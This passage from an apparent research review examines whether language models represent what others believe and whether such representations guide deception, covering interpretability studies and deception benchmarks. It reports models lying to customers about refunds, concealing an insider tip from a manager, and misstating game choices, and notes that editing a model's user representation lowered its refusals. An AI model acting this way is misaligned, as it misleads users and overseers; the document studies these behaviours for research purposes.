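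2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the labels for Carla and the cup next to the label for coffee, which amounts to "character 2, object 2, drink 2". This ties the three together (layers 33 to 38).
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the last token of the prompt. There they form a query that matches the key at "coffee", so attention brings back the label "drink 2".
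4. The last token now holds "drink 2" but not yet the word (layers 34 to 52). Between layers 52 and 56, another match between query and key fetches "coffee" itself.

Steps 3 and 4 are both what Prakash and colleagues call lookbacks. The model puts one copy of a label where the information is and another where the information will be used, and attention later connects the two copies. This is a sensible way to process a story when the question comes at the end, because the model processes the story before the text shows which of many possible questions it will have to answer.

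The best evidence for this account comes from an intervention on the model's activations. The researchers ran the model on another story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the right answer is now drink 1. They then copied the last token's activations from this run into the run on the original story. When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 stories they tested, because by then the activations contained the word itself. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The model should give this answer if the copied activations mean "drink 1" and it then looks up drink 1 in the original story.

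So far, this method only keeps track of who put what where, and it would presumably work just as well for asking what Carla poured into the cup. Belief becomes relevant when the question is about something the character didn't do. When asked what Bob believes the cup contains, the model should answer "unknown", as instructed for cases where a character is unaware of something. If the story adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the answer becomes "coffee".

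Prakash and colleagues traced this change to another lookback. The model creates a label at the sentence about who can see whom and copies it to the words of the question. When the copies match, attention brings information about Carla forward to the question. This information seems to include her ordering ID, though stories with only two characters aren't enough to determine exactly what it contains.

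To test this, the researchers took activations from a story in which one character could see the other and copied them into one where he couldn't. Replacing the activations at the sentence about sight changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only from about layer 10 to layer 23. Replacing those at the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither replacement worked alone, but the two together did, as we would expect if the copies have to match.

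The 80 stories were ones the model had answered correctly, so the account explains how the model succeeds but not how often. Each character in these stories fills a different container, so Bob may not know what is in Carla's cup, but he isn't mistaken about it. The researchers report that the mechanism also operates in BigToM stories, where characters like Noor can be mistaken.

### A blue cup that is really red

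Steele and colleagues wanted to know where their model separates what someone believes from what is true when the two conflict. Given the text "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", the model should complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

Researchers searched for a small part of the model's activations that controls its answer, which they call the value slot. Copying only this part from a run on a sentence where Anna believes the cup is red into a run where she believes it is blue changes the answer to red. They found one value slot using questions about Anna's belief and another using questions about the facts, then tested each on the other kind of question.

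The parts were nearly interchangeable. Across both directions, a part found with one kind of question had 95% of its usual effect on the other kind in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B. The slot therefore holds a colour but does not determine whether that colour is the real one or the one Anna believes is real.

Another small part of the activations, at the end of the question, makes that difference. Steele and colleagues call it the router. They found it using a separate text about a different object in a different colour, for example one saying that Anna believes a hat is green. They copied part of that text's activations into the run about the cup at the end of "The cup is", which the model normally completes with the true colour, red. The model now answered "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup is. The copied part switched the question from the facts to Anna's belief,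 and it did so every time. If it had carried a colour, the answer would have been "green". A router for reality switched the question from belief to the facts in the same way. Using either router for the other's job recovered at most 28% of the effect.

The model also uses these routers when nobody copies anything into it. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on questions about belief from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router reduced its accuracy on questions about the facts from 100% to 2%. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

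A probe could easily have been misleading here. At the word for the colour, it could classify the colour with perfect accuracy as part of the belief or part of the facts, but the slot that controls the answer doesn't depend on this information. Similarly, the toy system at the door had activations that tracked the visitor's belief perfectly but didn't affect its output. Because the same slot is used for both the belief and the facts, anyone who tries to change a model's representation of Anna's belief also has to check that its representation of the facts stays the same.

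### Beliefs that depend on what someone saw

In another test by Steele and colleagues, the model has to infer a character's belief from what she saw. Anna paints the cup blue and Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think the cup is blue. Switching whom Carol saw changed the model's answer in 99% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, and about as often in two other models. When the text stated what a character believed, adding a sentence about what she could see changed the answer in at most 5% of cases.

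The model arrives at stated and inferred beliefs differently but stores them in much the same place. In the base models (those without further training on instructions), a slot found with one kind of belief controlled the other at 74% to 97% of full strength. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B with further training, the slot found with stated beliefs had only 47% of its usual effect on inferred ones, while the slot found with inferred beliefs had 89% of its usual effect on stated ones. Steele and colleagues think the inference from sight reaches the slot through the lookback that Prakash and colleagues described. This leaves open whether the model represents Carol's belief or only what she saw.

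They also combined the two by telling GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, that a character believed an object was one colour and that somebody then painted it another. The model gave the new colour as her belief in 91% of cases when she saw this happen, and the old colour in 84% when she didn't. This comes close to what the effect condition requires, since the model works out how an event would change somebody's belief. But a deceiver would have to work out the effect of its own words, rather than of someone painting an object.

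The ability appears somewhere between 3 and 7 billion weights. Three models of about 3 billion failed the test with Carol, and three of about 7 billion passed it. Qwen2.5-3B answered 87% correctly, but its accuracy varied by 28 points depending on which painter came last, so it was partly repeating the latest colour. The boundary depends partly on how the researchers asked. With four worked examples in the prompt, the same model again reached 87%, and the order no longer mattered. The examples didn't help it when a belief conflicted with the facts, but they brought the 7-billion version to 95%.

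A model with 7 billion weights may not be able to track beliefs in general. Trott and colleagues' best model had 13 billion weights and got a quarter of their passages wrong. Short sentences about painted cups are easier than stories about wine, and Steele and colleagues list their small number of templates as a limitation.

The crime boss Maximilian wanted Alessandro to believe something about what Maximilian believed, which adds one more level of belief. Steele and colleagues tested nested beliefs of this kind with sentences such as "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is", where Ben is wrong and Anna knows the truth. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B was right in 9% of cases and usually gave the cup's true colour, while the version with further training was right in 94%. The base version made no errors once the prompt walked it through the steps. In the trained version, the slot for an ordinary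 belief also controlled the nested one, at 90% of full strength. This result comes from a single model, but it suggests that a model might not need much new machinery for a plan like Maximilian's.

### Characters and users

David, Noor, Bob and Anna are characters in a text, not people the model is addressing. The model is also not deceiving anyone, since its task is to report correctly what a character thinks. These studies therefore provide evidence only about the current-belief condition, and only for third parties. A model that does well on them might still not consider what the person it is addressing believes, just as a seller who is excellent at following who knows what in a detective novel might never consider what his customer knows about the car.

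Other researchers have studied what models represent about their users, though mostly what kind of person the user is. Yida Chen and colleagues, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), trained probes on Llama-2-Chat to identify a user's age, gender, education and social class. They added a line such as "I think the age of this user is" after the user's last message and read the activations there. The probes were right at least 94% of the time. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that a simple classifier could predict these attributes almost as well from the users' words alone. Language models had written the conversations to fit each attribute, so the users' words contained clues to it.

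Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, made a stronger case by changing the representation. They asked a model multiple-choice questions about the user of a real conversation. They then trained a small add-on to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers, so that a second copy of the model could give the same answers from those numbers without seeing the conversation. Editing the numbers changed Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the user in 78% of cases, compared with 13% for a random edit. The edits weren't very precise, since they also changed answers about other attributes in 37% of cases. Editing the user's apparent intent from hostile to harmless lowered the model's refusal rate on the same harmful requests from 98% to 62%.

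This is a representation of the person the model is addressing, and it affects what the model does. The 13 attributes include the user's education, trust in AI and sophistication of reasoning, but not whether the user believes a particular fact. A belief-guided seller needs to know whether this buyer has heard about the crack, which is hard to infer from her education.

Holmov and colleagues also report that, in Llama, probes trained on users who announce their attributes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar announcements but only 0.43 on natural conversations. A probe for what a user knows, if trained on buyers who say "I know about the crack", might well miss a buyer who asks what it costs to replace an engine block.

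Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, comes closer to studying particular beliefs because it often involves a user who says something false. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), a user's stated opinion shifted the model's answer, but the user's claim to be an expert made no real difference. According to *Social Priors* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that a model's assumptions about its user, such as what the user wants, predict how sycophantic its answer will be, and that changing the model's representation of these assumptions changes its sycophancy.

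But a model can respond to a user's false belief without representing it as the user's. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models also revise their answers when the same kind of claim comes from an outside source, and that the parts of the network that make a model defer to users also help it update on new information in general. On this account, the model gives the user's claim too much weight as evidence about the world. If it comes to represent the claim as true, its agreement is an error like Mary's with her phone, and does not meet the falsity condition.

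## Whether the target's beliefs guide deceptive answers

A language model could represent what its user believes and still mislead him for reasons unrelated to that representation, just as a clerk who knows what a customer believes may still read his answer off a card. The selection condition excludes such cases because it requires the deceiver to choose its words for their effect on the target's belief. In most experiments relevant to this condition, researchers tell a model different things about its target and record whether it still deceives.

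### Deceiving a burglar

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner, who devised the false-belief task, already treated deceit as evidence of a theory of mind in 1983. Thilo Hagendorff tested language models on deception tasks in *Deception abilities emerged in large language models* (2024). In one scenario a burglar asks where an expensive object is, and the model has to choose what to tell him. Larger models of the time, such as GPT-4, could pick the answer that would send him to the wrong room. In harder versions, which Hagendorff calls second-order, the burglar expects a trick, so the model has to tell the truth to mislead him. Models could solve some of these too, especially if they reasoned step by step first. (Hagendorff counts differently from Dennett, for whom even the simpler plan is second-order.)

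A model that sends every burglar to the wrong room would fail the second-order tasks, but one that follows the rule "name the wrong room unless he expects a trick" would pass both kinds of task. Shkolnikov objects that the prompts described what everyone knew and supplied a goal that only deception could achieve. The models had to work out an answer from beliefs stated in the text, as in a logic puzzle. Hagendorff's results are good evidence that models have had this ability for some time, but they don't show whether models use it when a prompt doesn't lay out the beliefs and the goal.

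### A message that arrives too late

In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) gave 18 models a reason to deceive without asking them to. Each model played a game in which it and another player each pick A or B. The model earns 20 points if the letters match, and the other player earns 20 if they differ. The model picks in secret and sends a message, and then the other player picks. A model that has picked A can gain by writing "I picked B", because a player who believes this will pick A.

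In another version, the other player picks before the model writes, so the message cannot affect the game. Each model played each version 144 times. Eleven of the 18 models misstated their choice significantly more often when the message could affect the game. At Taylor and Bergen's threshold, we would expect about one model to pass by chance. The same 11 models also misstated their choice more often than in a version where nobody could earn points, but this difference remained significant for only four after a correction for multiple comparisons.

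These results rule out a fixed habit of misstating choices in those models. A model that reported its choices at random would be wrong equally often regardless of when the message arrived. But the change in timing doesn't affect whether the other player ends up with a false belief. In both versions, that player learns the model's choice only at the end of the game, so a false message still misleads them, even though the model no longer gains anything from it.

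A model that responds to the timing might represent Courtland's whole chain, in which its words cause a belief and the belief causes a move, or it might represent only that messages sent before a move tend to influence that move. Courtland would put the second kind of model at level three. Taylor and Bergen make no claim about what goes on inside the models, and they themselves cite Mitchell's scale to argue that behaviour can be deceptive without any intention to deceive.

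Their original prompt didn't specify what the other player knew. When they stated this in a follow-up with one model, Llama 3 70B, the model misstated its choice significantly less often in the competitive game. They suggest that the model may be sensitive to its partner's beliefs, or merely to a more explicit prompt.

### A manager who already knows

In a September 2026 preprint, Shkolnikov came closer to the selection condition by varying what the target already knew. He adapted an earlier test in which a language model plays Alpha, an automated stock trader. Sally gives Alpha a confidential tip about a merger, and Alpha buys shares. Its manager, Amy, then asks, "Did non-public information reach you before the announcement?"

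In one version of the prompt, Amy knows nothing about the origin of any trade except what Alpha reports. In the other, she has already received Sally's message and knows that Alpha heard about the merger early. Both versions specify that the report won't affect the gains from the trade, so Alpha has no money at stake in what it reports.

Shkolnikov used two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which let him measure the probability of each answer before the model picked one. He calculated

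preference for concealing = P(concealing answer) / (P(concealing answer) + P(truthful answer))

If a model gives "No" a probability of 0.6 and "Yes" 0.2, its preference for concealing is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. This preference was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when Amy didn't already know than when she did. A model that concealed regardless of what Amy knew would have shown no difference.

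The size of the effect depended heavily on how Amy put her question. In some runs she asked negatively, for example "Was the merger unknown to you until it was announced publicly?" Here the concealing answer is "Yes". The table gives the rise in the preference for concealing when Amy didn't know, in percentage points:

| How Amy asks | Concealing answer | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positively | "No" | 59 | 25 |
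| Negatively | "Yes" | 8 | 1 |
| Average of both | | 33 | 13 |

A system that picks its answer to keep Amy ignorant should use whichever word achieves that. Suppose telling the model that Amy doesn't know has two separate effects, a shift of c points toward concealing and a shift of n points toward the word "No". If these add, the total effect is c + n for positive questions and c − n for negative ones. This gives c = 33.5 and n = 25.5 for Gemma, and c = 13 and n = 12 for Qwen. Under these assumptions, the description of Amy pushed Qwen toward "No" almost as strongly as toward concealing.

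The two effects may not add up like this. Negative questions are harder to follow, and a model that hardly ever conceals on them can't conceal much less. But Shkolnikov is right to warn against quoting the averages without the breakdown.

The description in which Amy knows about the tip also states the true answer to her question, that somebody told Alpha about the merger before it was public. A model might become more truthful because the truth now appears a second time in its prompt, rather than because Amy knows it.

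Shkolnikov ran a follow-up experiment that could have helped show whether the models concealed information in order to affect Amy's belief. If they did, they should have concealed less when she had a complete independent record of the trade's origin or wouldn't read Alpha's report. He gave her no record, a partial one or a complete one, and varied whether she would read the report at all. He also asked the models how much the report could change what she concluded. In the first run, the models failed checks of whether they understood the set-up. After he revised the prompts, they still didn't treat the partial record as falling between the other two. He concludes that the follow-up doesn't establish that a change in Amy's belief explains the original effect.

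Another of his experiments resembles the case of the seller whose brother wants to buy the car. He told Alpha to maximise returns, and varied whether concealing the tip would preserve the trade's gains or forfeit them. A system that deceives for profit should stop when deception loses money. On positive questions, the instruction to maximise returns increased Gemma's preference for concealing by 12 points when concealing preserved the gains and by 3 points when it forfeited them; for Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. The effect shrank but never reversed. However, the models did poorly on questions about which answer would forfeit the gains, so they may just have lost track of which answer was profitable.

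All of these experiments changed the prompt. A sentence about Amy's knowledge alters the model's activations at every later word, including any that represent what Amy has received, what she believes, which words have appeared recently and what kind of story this is. Any of these could cause the answer to change. Shkolnikov's results therefore rule out a fixed habit, but not a rule such as "admit the tip if the manager has received the message". A prompt in which Amy received the message but took it for a joke would separate her belief from what she received, though someone who thinks the model follows such a rule could add an exception for jokes.

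### Readings from inside a deceiving model

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a benchmark in which a model handles customer service for a company. The customer is entitled to something the company would rather not provide, such as a refund to her card. Before the conversation, the researchers ask the model a neutral question to make sure it knows what the customer is entitled to.

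The customer is a second language model that begins with low, medium or high trust, which affects how readily it checks what it is told. The model under test can only infer the trust level from the conversation. Among the 11 models that lied most readily without being told to, suspicious customers caught 72% of the lies and trusting ones caught 32%. Yet the models lied in about 38% of cases at every level of trust.

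The steady rate of lying is compatible with both belief guidance and habit. The company's private instructions, at least in the refund example, penalise only paying out, not a failed lie, so a deceiver guided by the customer's beliefs would probably have little reason to lie less often to a customer who is unlikely to believe it. Similarly, if the car seller lost nothing by a failed denial, he would do best to deny the crack unless he was certain that the buyer knew about it.

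The researchers also examined the internal activations of two of the models, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 16 short scenarios separate from the main conversations. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a network into scores for words the model might go on to say. For a question about whether a customer was entitled to something, they subtracted the score for "no" from the score for "yes", once when the model was to answer honestly and once when it was instructed to deny the entitlement.

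At the end of the customer's question, the readings were similar under both kinds of instruction. As the answer began, the reading was lower in both models when they were about to lie. In Qwen, the reading at the end of the question also differed between customers who were entitled and those who weren't, even when the model was instructed to lie. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and caution that the readings don't directly measure belief or intention and don't show what caused the answer.

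That caution seems right, especially about the drop at the start of the answer. A model that is about to say "no" will give "no" a higher score, so the drop may only reflect the lie it is about to tell. Qwen's reading at the end of the question is more interesting, because it suggests that the model has the truth available before it lies. But that truth is about what the company owes the customer, and the researchers didn't vary whether she already knew it. The readings are therefore evidence about the falsity condition but not about her beliefs.

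*AgentDecept*, a benchmark by Zhang, Yan and colleagues (October 2026), has the same limitation. They had models carry out everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and compared the models' reports to the user with what the models had done. They then trained probes to detect false claims, omissions and evasive wording. None of these labels depends on what the user believed. The probes also read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of the tasks, so even a perfect representation of the user's beliefs in GLM wouldn't show what guided the model that wrote the misleading report.

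### Probes for what the listener believes

Berger proposes looking for second-order beliefs, such as a model's representation of what its listener believes, in order to cover misleading truths as well as lies. In Bronston's case, a probe for the lawyer's beliefs could show that the lawyer now thinks Bronston never had a personal account.

To train such a probe, a researcher would need conversations in which the listener's belief varies while the speaker's statement and its truth stay the same. For the statement "the car is sound", some buyers would believe it, some would disbelieve it and some would have no opinion, both when the car is sound and when it isn't. Otherwise the probe might learn to detect whether the car is sound. She would also need buyers whose beliefs don't match what they have seen, such as those who couldn't read the inspection report.

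A probe like this would not detect deception by itself, because it should respond just as strongly to an honest model that corrects a user's mistake as to one that exploits the mistake. A researcher could add a truth probe to find cases in which a model represents p as false, represents the user as believing p, and says something that will keep the user believing it. Such cases would be worth investigating, but the clerk with the card could produce them too.

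### Changing the belief and nothing else

To test for selection, a researcher has to change the model's representation of the target's belief during a deceptive exchange, while leaving the prompt and the model's own view of the facts as they were. With Amy as the target, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Find the representation in conversations that involve no deception, using varied listeners like those described above. The listener should be the person the model is addressing, since a model might represent its user differently from a character in a story.
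2. Check that changing this representation changes the model's answer to "What does the user think happened?" but not its answer to "What happened?"
3. Give the model a reason to deceive Amy, with no instruction to do so, in a prompt that says she knows nothing about the tip. Measure its preference for concealing.
4. Run the same prompt again, but change the activations so that they represent Amy as knowing about the tip, and measure the preference again.
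5. Do the reverse with a prompt that says she knows.

It matters that the third step includes no instruction to lie, because a model following such an instruction may lie whatever it thinks the target believes. In KnownLieBench, Gemini-2.5-Flash lied to suspicious customers in 9% of cases when it had only an incentive and in 88% when it was instructed to lie. Llama-3.1-8B lied to them in 50% of cases with only an incentive, and anyone can read and change its activations, so at least one model is suitable for study.

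The three explanations make different predictions. Suppose the behaviour rule is "conceal the tip unless Amy has received Sally's message". The table shows what should happen to the preference for concealing, starting from a prompt in which Amy has received nothing and knows nothing:

| What the researcher changes | Habit | Behaviour rule | Belief guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy's belief, so that she now knows | No change | No change | Falls |
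| What Amy has received, with her belief held fixed | No change | Falls | No change |
| Amy's belief, when she won't read the answer | No change | No change | Little or no change |
| A random direction, by the same amount | No change | No change | No change |

In the second row, the later layers would normally infer from the message that Amy knows, so the researcher has to restore the original activations for her belief. The third row is there because a model could follow a rule about belief itself, "conceal from anyone who doesn't know", without considering the effect of its answer. If Amy won't read the answer, concealing can't keep her ignorant, so a model that chooses its answer to keep her ignorant has no reason to take her current belief into account.

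The size of the change also matters. Suppose that telling Gemma in the prompt that Amy knows lowers its preference for concealing from 70% to 37%, a fall of 33 points. If changing only the representation of Amy's belief lowers it from 70% to 45%, that change reproduces 25 of the 33 points, or about three-quarters of the effect. If it lowers the preference by only 2 points, no more than changing a random direction does, the sentence about Amy probably affects the preference in some other way.

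If the answer stays the same, the model may have retrieved Amy's belief again from the earlier sentence about her, so the researcher would have to make the change in several places and layers. The second step would at least show that the change affects the model's statements about the user's belief.

A positive result could mislead if the direction represents honesty in general, because changing it would then make the model admit the tip regardless of what Amy knew. To check, the researcher could give Alpha another secret that Amy hasn't heard about, such as a second trade, and ask about it. If the direction represents only what Amy knows about the merger, changing it should leave the model just as willing to conceal the second trade. The researcher should also word every question both positively and negatively, because wording mattered so much in Shkolnikov's results.

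The hardest part may be keeping the model's own view of the facts fixed, because the models that Steele and colleagues studied used the same slot for beliefs and facts. The researcher therefore needs to apply the same change when asking the model what happened and when asking it what Amy thinks.

None of the studies described here has done this experiment. Shkolnikov had a suitable task and open models but changed only prompts. Steele and colleagues changed representations of belief, but their task used sentences about coloured cups and gave the model nobody to deceive.

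### Beliefs that appear only in written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model writes "Amy hasn't seen Sally's message, so she'll believe me" and then denies the tip. Its activations may contain no lasting representation of Amy's belief before it writes this sentence, but the text records her belief, and the model processes that text when it produces the answer. It would be odd to disqualify the model for relying on written text, since a person who plans a lie on paper is no less of a deceiver. If the sentence about Amy influences the choice of answer, it can help the model meet the selection condition.

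But the sentence may have no such influence. Shkolnikov found that models readily explained choices with reasons that hadn't led to those choices. In one experiment, a random draw picked a number for the model, and the model then gave reasons for picking it. When he let the models reason about Amy's question, about 87% of the reasoning texts stated the answer before he measured the preference, so he had to cut the texts off before the answer and measure again.

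Reasoning that comes before a deceptive answer may also leave out the target's beliefs. In an example from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, Llama-3.1-8B writes privately, "I need to issue a refund without giving in to their request", then invents a rule about store credit. The private sentence includes the customer's request and the model's goal, but not what the customer will believe. Taylor and Bergen found that four reasoning models wrote more before misstating their choice than before stating it correctly. Their search for words such as "mislead" and "trick" gave mixed results after they adjusted for the extra length.

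A researcher could replace "Amy hasn't seen Sally's message" in the reasoning with "Amy has seen Sally's message" and let the model continue. If it now admits the tip, the sentence affects the answer. But this changes the wording, so it has the same weakness as changing the prompt. The replacement also mentions what Amy saw rather than what she believes, so "Amy saw the message but thinks it was a joke" would be a better test.

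She could also combine this with the change to activations. In one run, she changes the representation of Amy's belief and lets the model write new reasoning. In another, she makes the same change but forces the model to keep its original reasoning. If the answer changes only when the model can rewrite its reasoning, the belief affects the answer through the written reasoning. If the answer changes in both runs, the activations affect it directly, and anyone who reads only the reasoning could miss what guided the deception.

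## Whether these internal patterns count as beliefs about beliefs

If the experiment with Amy worked, and changing one pattern of activations made a model admit the tip, that pattern would be an internal counterpart of Amy's belief, which is all that Whiten and Byrne meant by a representation. A sceptic could still deny that the model believes anything about her, because the mercury in a thermometer is a counterpart of the temperature and we don't usually say that thermometers have beliefs.

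A belief about a belief differs from other beliefs only in its subject. If a model can believe that a car is sound, it doesn't need another kind of state to believe that the buyer thinks so. Philosophers have mostly written their standards for what counts as a belief with objects like cars in mind, but the same standards apply to beliefs about what a buyer thinks.

### Standards for belief and representation

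Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for an internal state that we might call a belief:

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about things on which the model ought to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it respects logic and ignores wording, so a model that marks "Paris is in France" as true marks "Paris is not in France" as false.
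- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works across subjects, from cities to plants.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

A state can meet each of the four criteria to some degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that there may be no language model with a state that does well on all of them. They require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. If its supposed beliefs were mostly wrong and it performed just as well, there would be little point in calling them beliefs. Uniformity is more for the researcher's benefit. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but no single state that anyone could look up.

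To illustrate use, they imagine asking a model what to take on a rainy day. It recommends an umbrella. A researcher then shifts its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false", and it recommends a newspaper instead. This would be evidence that this internal state guides the model's advice. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. If a researcher changes a noun from plural to singular inside a model, the model should write "is" instead of "are". But the effect of a belief depends on other factors, such as whether the model is honest. An honest model and a deceitful one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write different things.

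Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks more generally when a pattern of activations represents some property of a text. She offers three criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

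Harding measures information as the amount by which the activations reduce our uncertainty:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the property, h stands for the activations, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains given the activations. A probe's average loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so subtracting the loss from H(Z) gives a minimum for the information the activations carry about the property. Suppose half the buyers in a set of conversations know about the cracked engine block, which makes H(Z) one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. If a probe always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, its loss is −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, so the activations carry at least 0.85 bits about what the buyer knows.

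To test whether the system uses the information, the researcher removes it and checks if the system does worse. Nobody knows how the later layers read the information, so Harding requires the removal to work against every plausible probe, not just the one the researcher trained. The removal must also leave other information intact, which is difficult because the same activations carry information about many properties. In Amy's case, they probably carry information about both what she believes and what she has received.

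The concept of misrepresentation is used to explain failures. Harding imagines a model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. Information alone can't explain this error, because on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes it, a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true.

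Others don't think this criterion is necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that even a mostly inaccurate representation can lead to success at a particular task, so success and failure don't correspond exactly to representing and misrepresenting. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the criterion redundant for truth, since anything that can mark a claim as true can mark the wrong claim as true. That seems right, but the criterion suggests a useful test for deceivers. If a model mistakes an informed buyer for an unaware one, it should tell her a lie that cannot work, and the mistake should be visible in its activations before it lies.

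### How a truth probe and the slot-and-router finding measure up

In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann tested two of the first lie detectors and found that each relied on a single requirement. One, by Azaria and Mitchell, used probes selected for accuracy. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. Guessing would give about 50%.

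Burns and colleagues relied on a form of coherence, looking for a direction along which a statement and its negation have opposite values. Properties other than truth can also meet this condition. If most Westerners believe a statement, they presumably don't believe its negation, so a direction for "most Westerners believe this" would meet it too.

Adding negations doesn't solve this problem. Researchers need settled facts to train and test a probe, but scientists also accept these facts and anyone can verify them online, so the probe could be tracking whether a statement is true, accepted by scientists, or verifiable online. Researchers looking for beliefs about beliefs face the same difficulty, because in a typical story, what a character believes is also what she last saw.

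Marks and Tegmark later found that the direction for truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about the same cities, which is some evidence against uniformity. They also tested for use by changing the activations along such directions and checking whether this changed the model's classification of a statement as true or false.

Steele and colleagues take no position on whether their slot and router meet any standard for belief. The table gives a rough assessment, treating Harding's information as part of accuracy:

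| Standard | Truth probe | Slot and router |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, or information | Met on settled facts | Met for simple stories: the three main models got 90% to 98% of the belief questions right |
| Coherence | Poor in early probes, which failed on negations | Survives rewording in the one model tested; no tests of logical combinations |
| Uniformity | Doubtful, since the direction can change with the type of statement | Partly met: the slot holds materials as well as colours, but only in a few templates |
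| Use | Partly met, mostly for questions about whether a statement is true | Met for questions about what a character believes |
| Possible misrepresentation | Met, since a false statement can be marked true | Met, since copying in the wrong colour makes the model misreport the belief |

The slot also holds the cup's true colour, so it can't by itself be a belief about Anna's belief. If anything qualifies, it is the slot together with the router that selects her belief instead of the facts. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a router that the researchers found using "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it does not depend on one word.

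But the router may not be specific to belief. In a companion paper, Steele and colleagues report that a shared router also handles counterfactuals, pictures and other times. The neurons Jamali and colleagues recorded were more selective, since the classifier that decoded false beliefs from them failed on out-of-date photographs. A router that works for both Anna's opinion and a painting of the cup may represent only that the colour isn't the cup's actual colour. The model would then need something else to connect that colour with Anna.

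The evidence that the network uses these patterns is also narrow. Someone who believes that Anna thinks the cup is blue should be able to predict which cup she'll reach for when asked for a blue one. Steele and colleagues state that their tests don't cover predicting actions from beliefs. A deceiver needs to make such predictions because it wants the target to act on the false belief.

### Whether a belief needs an inner state

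Herrmann and Levinstein look inside language models partly because the usual ways of measuring beliefs don't work on these systems. We can offer a person a choice between a dollar if P is true and a dollar if Q is true, and her choice shows which she thinks is more likely. A language model can't collect the dollar, and we have no reason to think it would want it.

People disagree about whether a belief has to be something inside the believer. On a representational view, a system believes something only if some structure inside it, such as a sentence in an inner language, reflects what it believes. On the interpretive view held by Dennett, who sorted intentional systems into orders, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adopt this view for language models in *Difficulties with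 Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They think an explicit inner representation is perhaps sufficient for belief, but not necessary.

On an interpretive view, an inner representation can be enough for a belief about someone's beliefs only if it affects behaviour in the right way. The toy system at the door had a perfect internal record of what the visitor believed but never used it, so treating the system as having a view about the visitor would not help anyone predict what it says.

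People ascribed beliefs to one another successfully long before anyone could examine a brain, which counts in favour of the interpretive view. The view also allows the content of a belief to be vague. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who realises at the office that he has left his keycard at home. We could say he believes that it's on the bed, in the bedroom or in his coat pocket. Many such descriptions would predict the same behaviour, and there may be no fact about which is correct.

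The best-known objection to the interpretive view comes from Ned Block, who imagined a machine that stores a reply to every possible conversation. It might lie as skilfully as any human, but it only looks up its answers, and most of us would hesitate to say that it believes anything. A defender can answer that nobody could build this machine. As Smith and colleagues note, storing GPT-3's output for every possible input would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even with only 20 facts, each of which a listener can know, not know or be wrong about, she can be in 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, states of belief. A system that responds sensibly to all of them is very unlikely to have stored a separate response to each.

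An interpretive view has trouble distinguishing the two poker programs that bet in the same pattern, one by computing what its opponent can infer and the other by reading a table. An interpreter would have to change the rules, for example by adding a fourth card, to see that only the first adapts. A researcher who can look inside the programs can tell them apart without changing the rules.

Suppose a network lies flexibly. It takes account of whether its target heard the truth from a friend or misread a report, and it stops lying when a false belief wouldn't help it. Researchers search its activations but find no separate state for what the target believes. On an interpretive view, the network could still have beliefs about its target's beliefs and belong at level four. The target-belief criterion requires a representation, so the search would leave the network's level undecided.

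The search may have missed the state. The network might store the belief in several places, or build it out of simpler states for what the target saw, heard and trusted. Smith and colleagues also describe a harder possibility, that the belief is only tacit. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another that is then attacking, and it can be useful for its opponent to expect them. Yet the program needn't represent discovered attacks anywhere, since its search through moves may produce each one separately. Expecting to find a separate state for a tacit belief is similar to the mistake made by Gilbert Ryle's imagined visitor, who sees all the colleges and libraries at Oxford and then asks where the University is.

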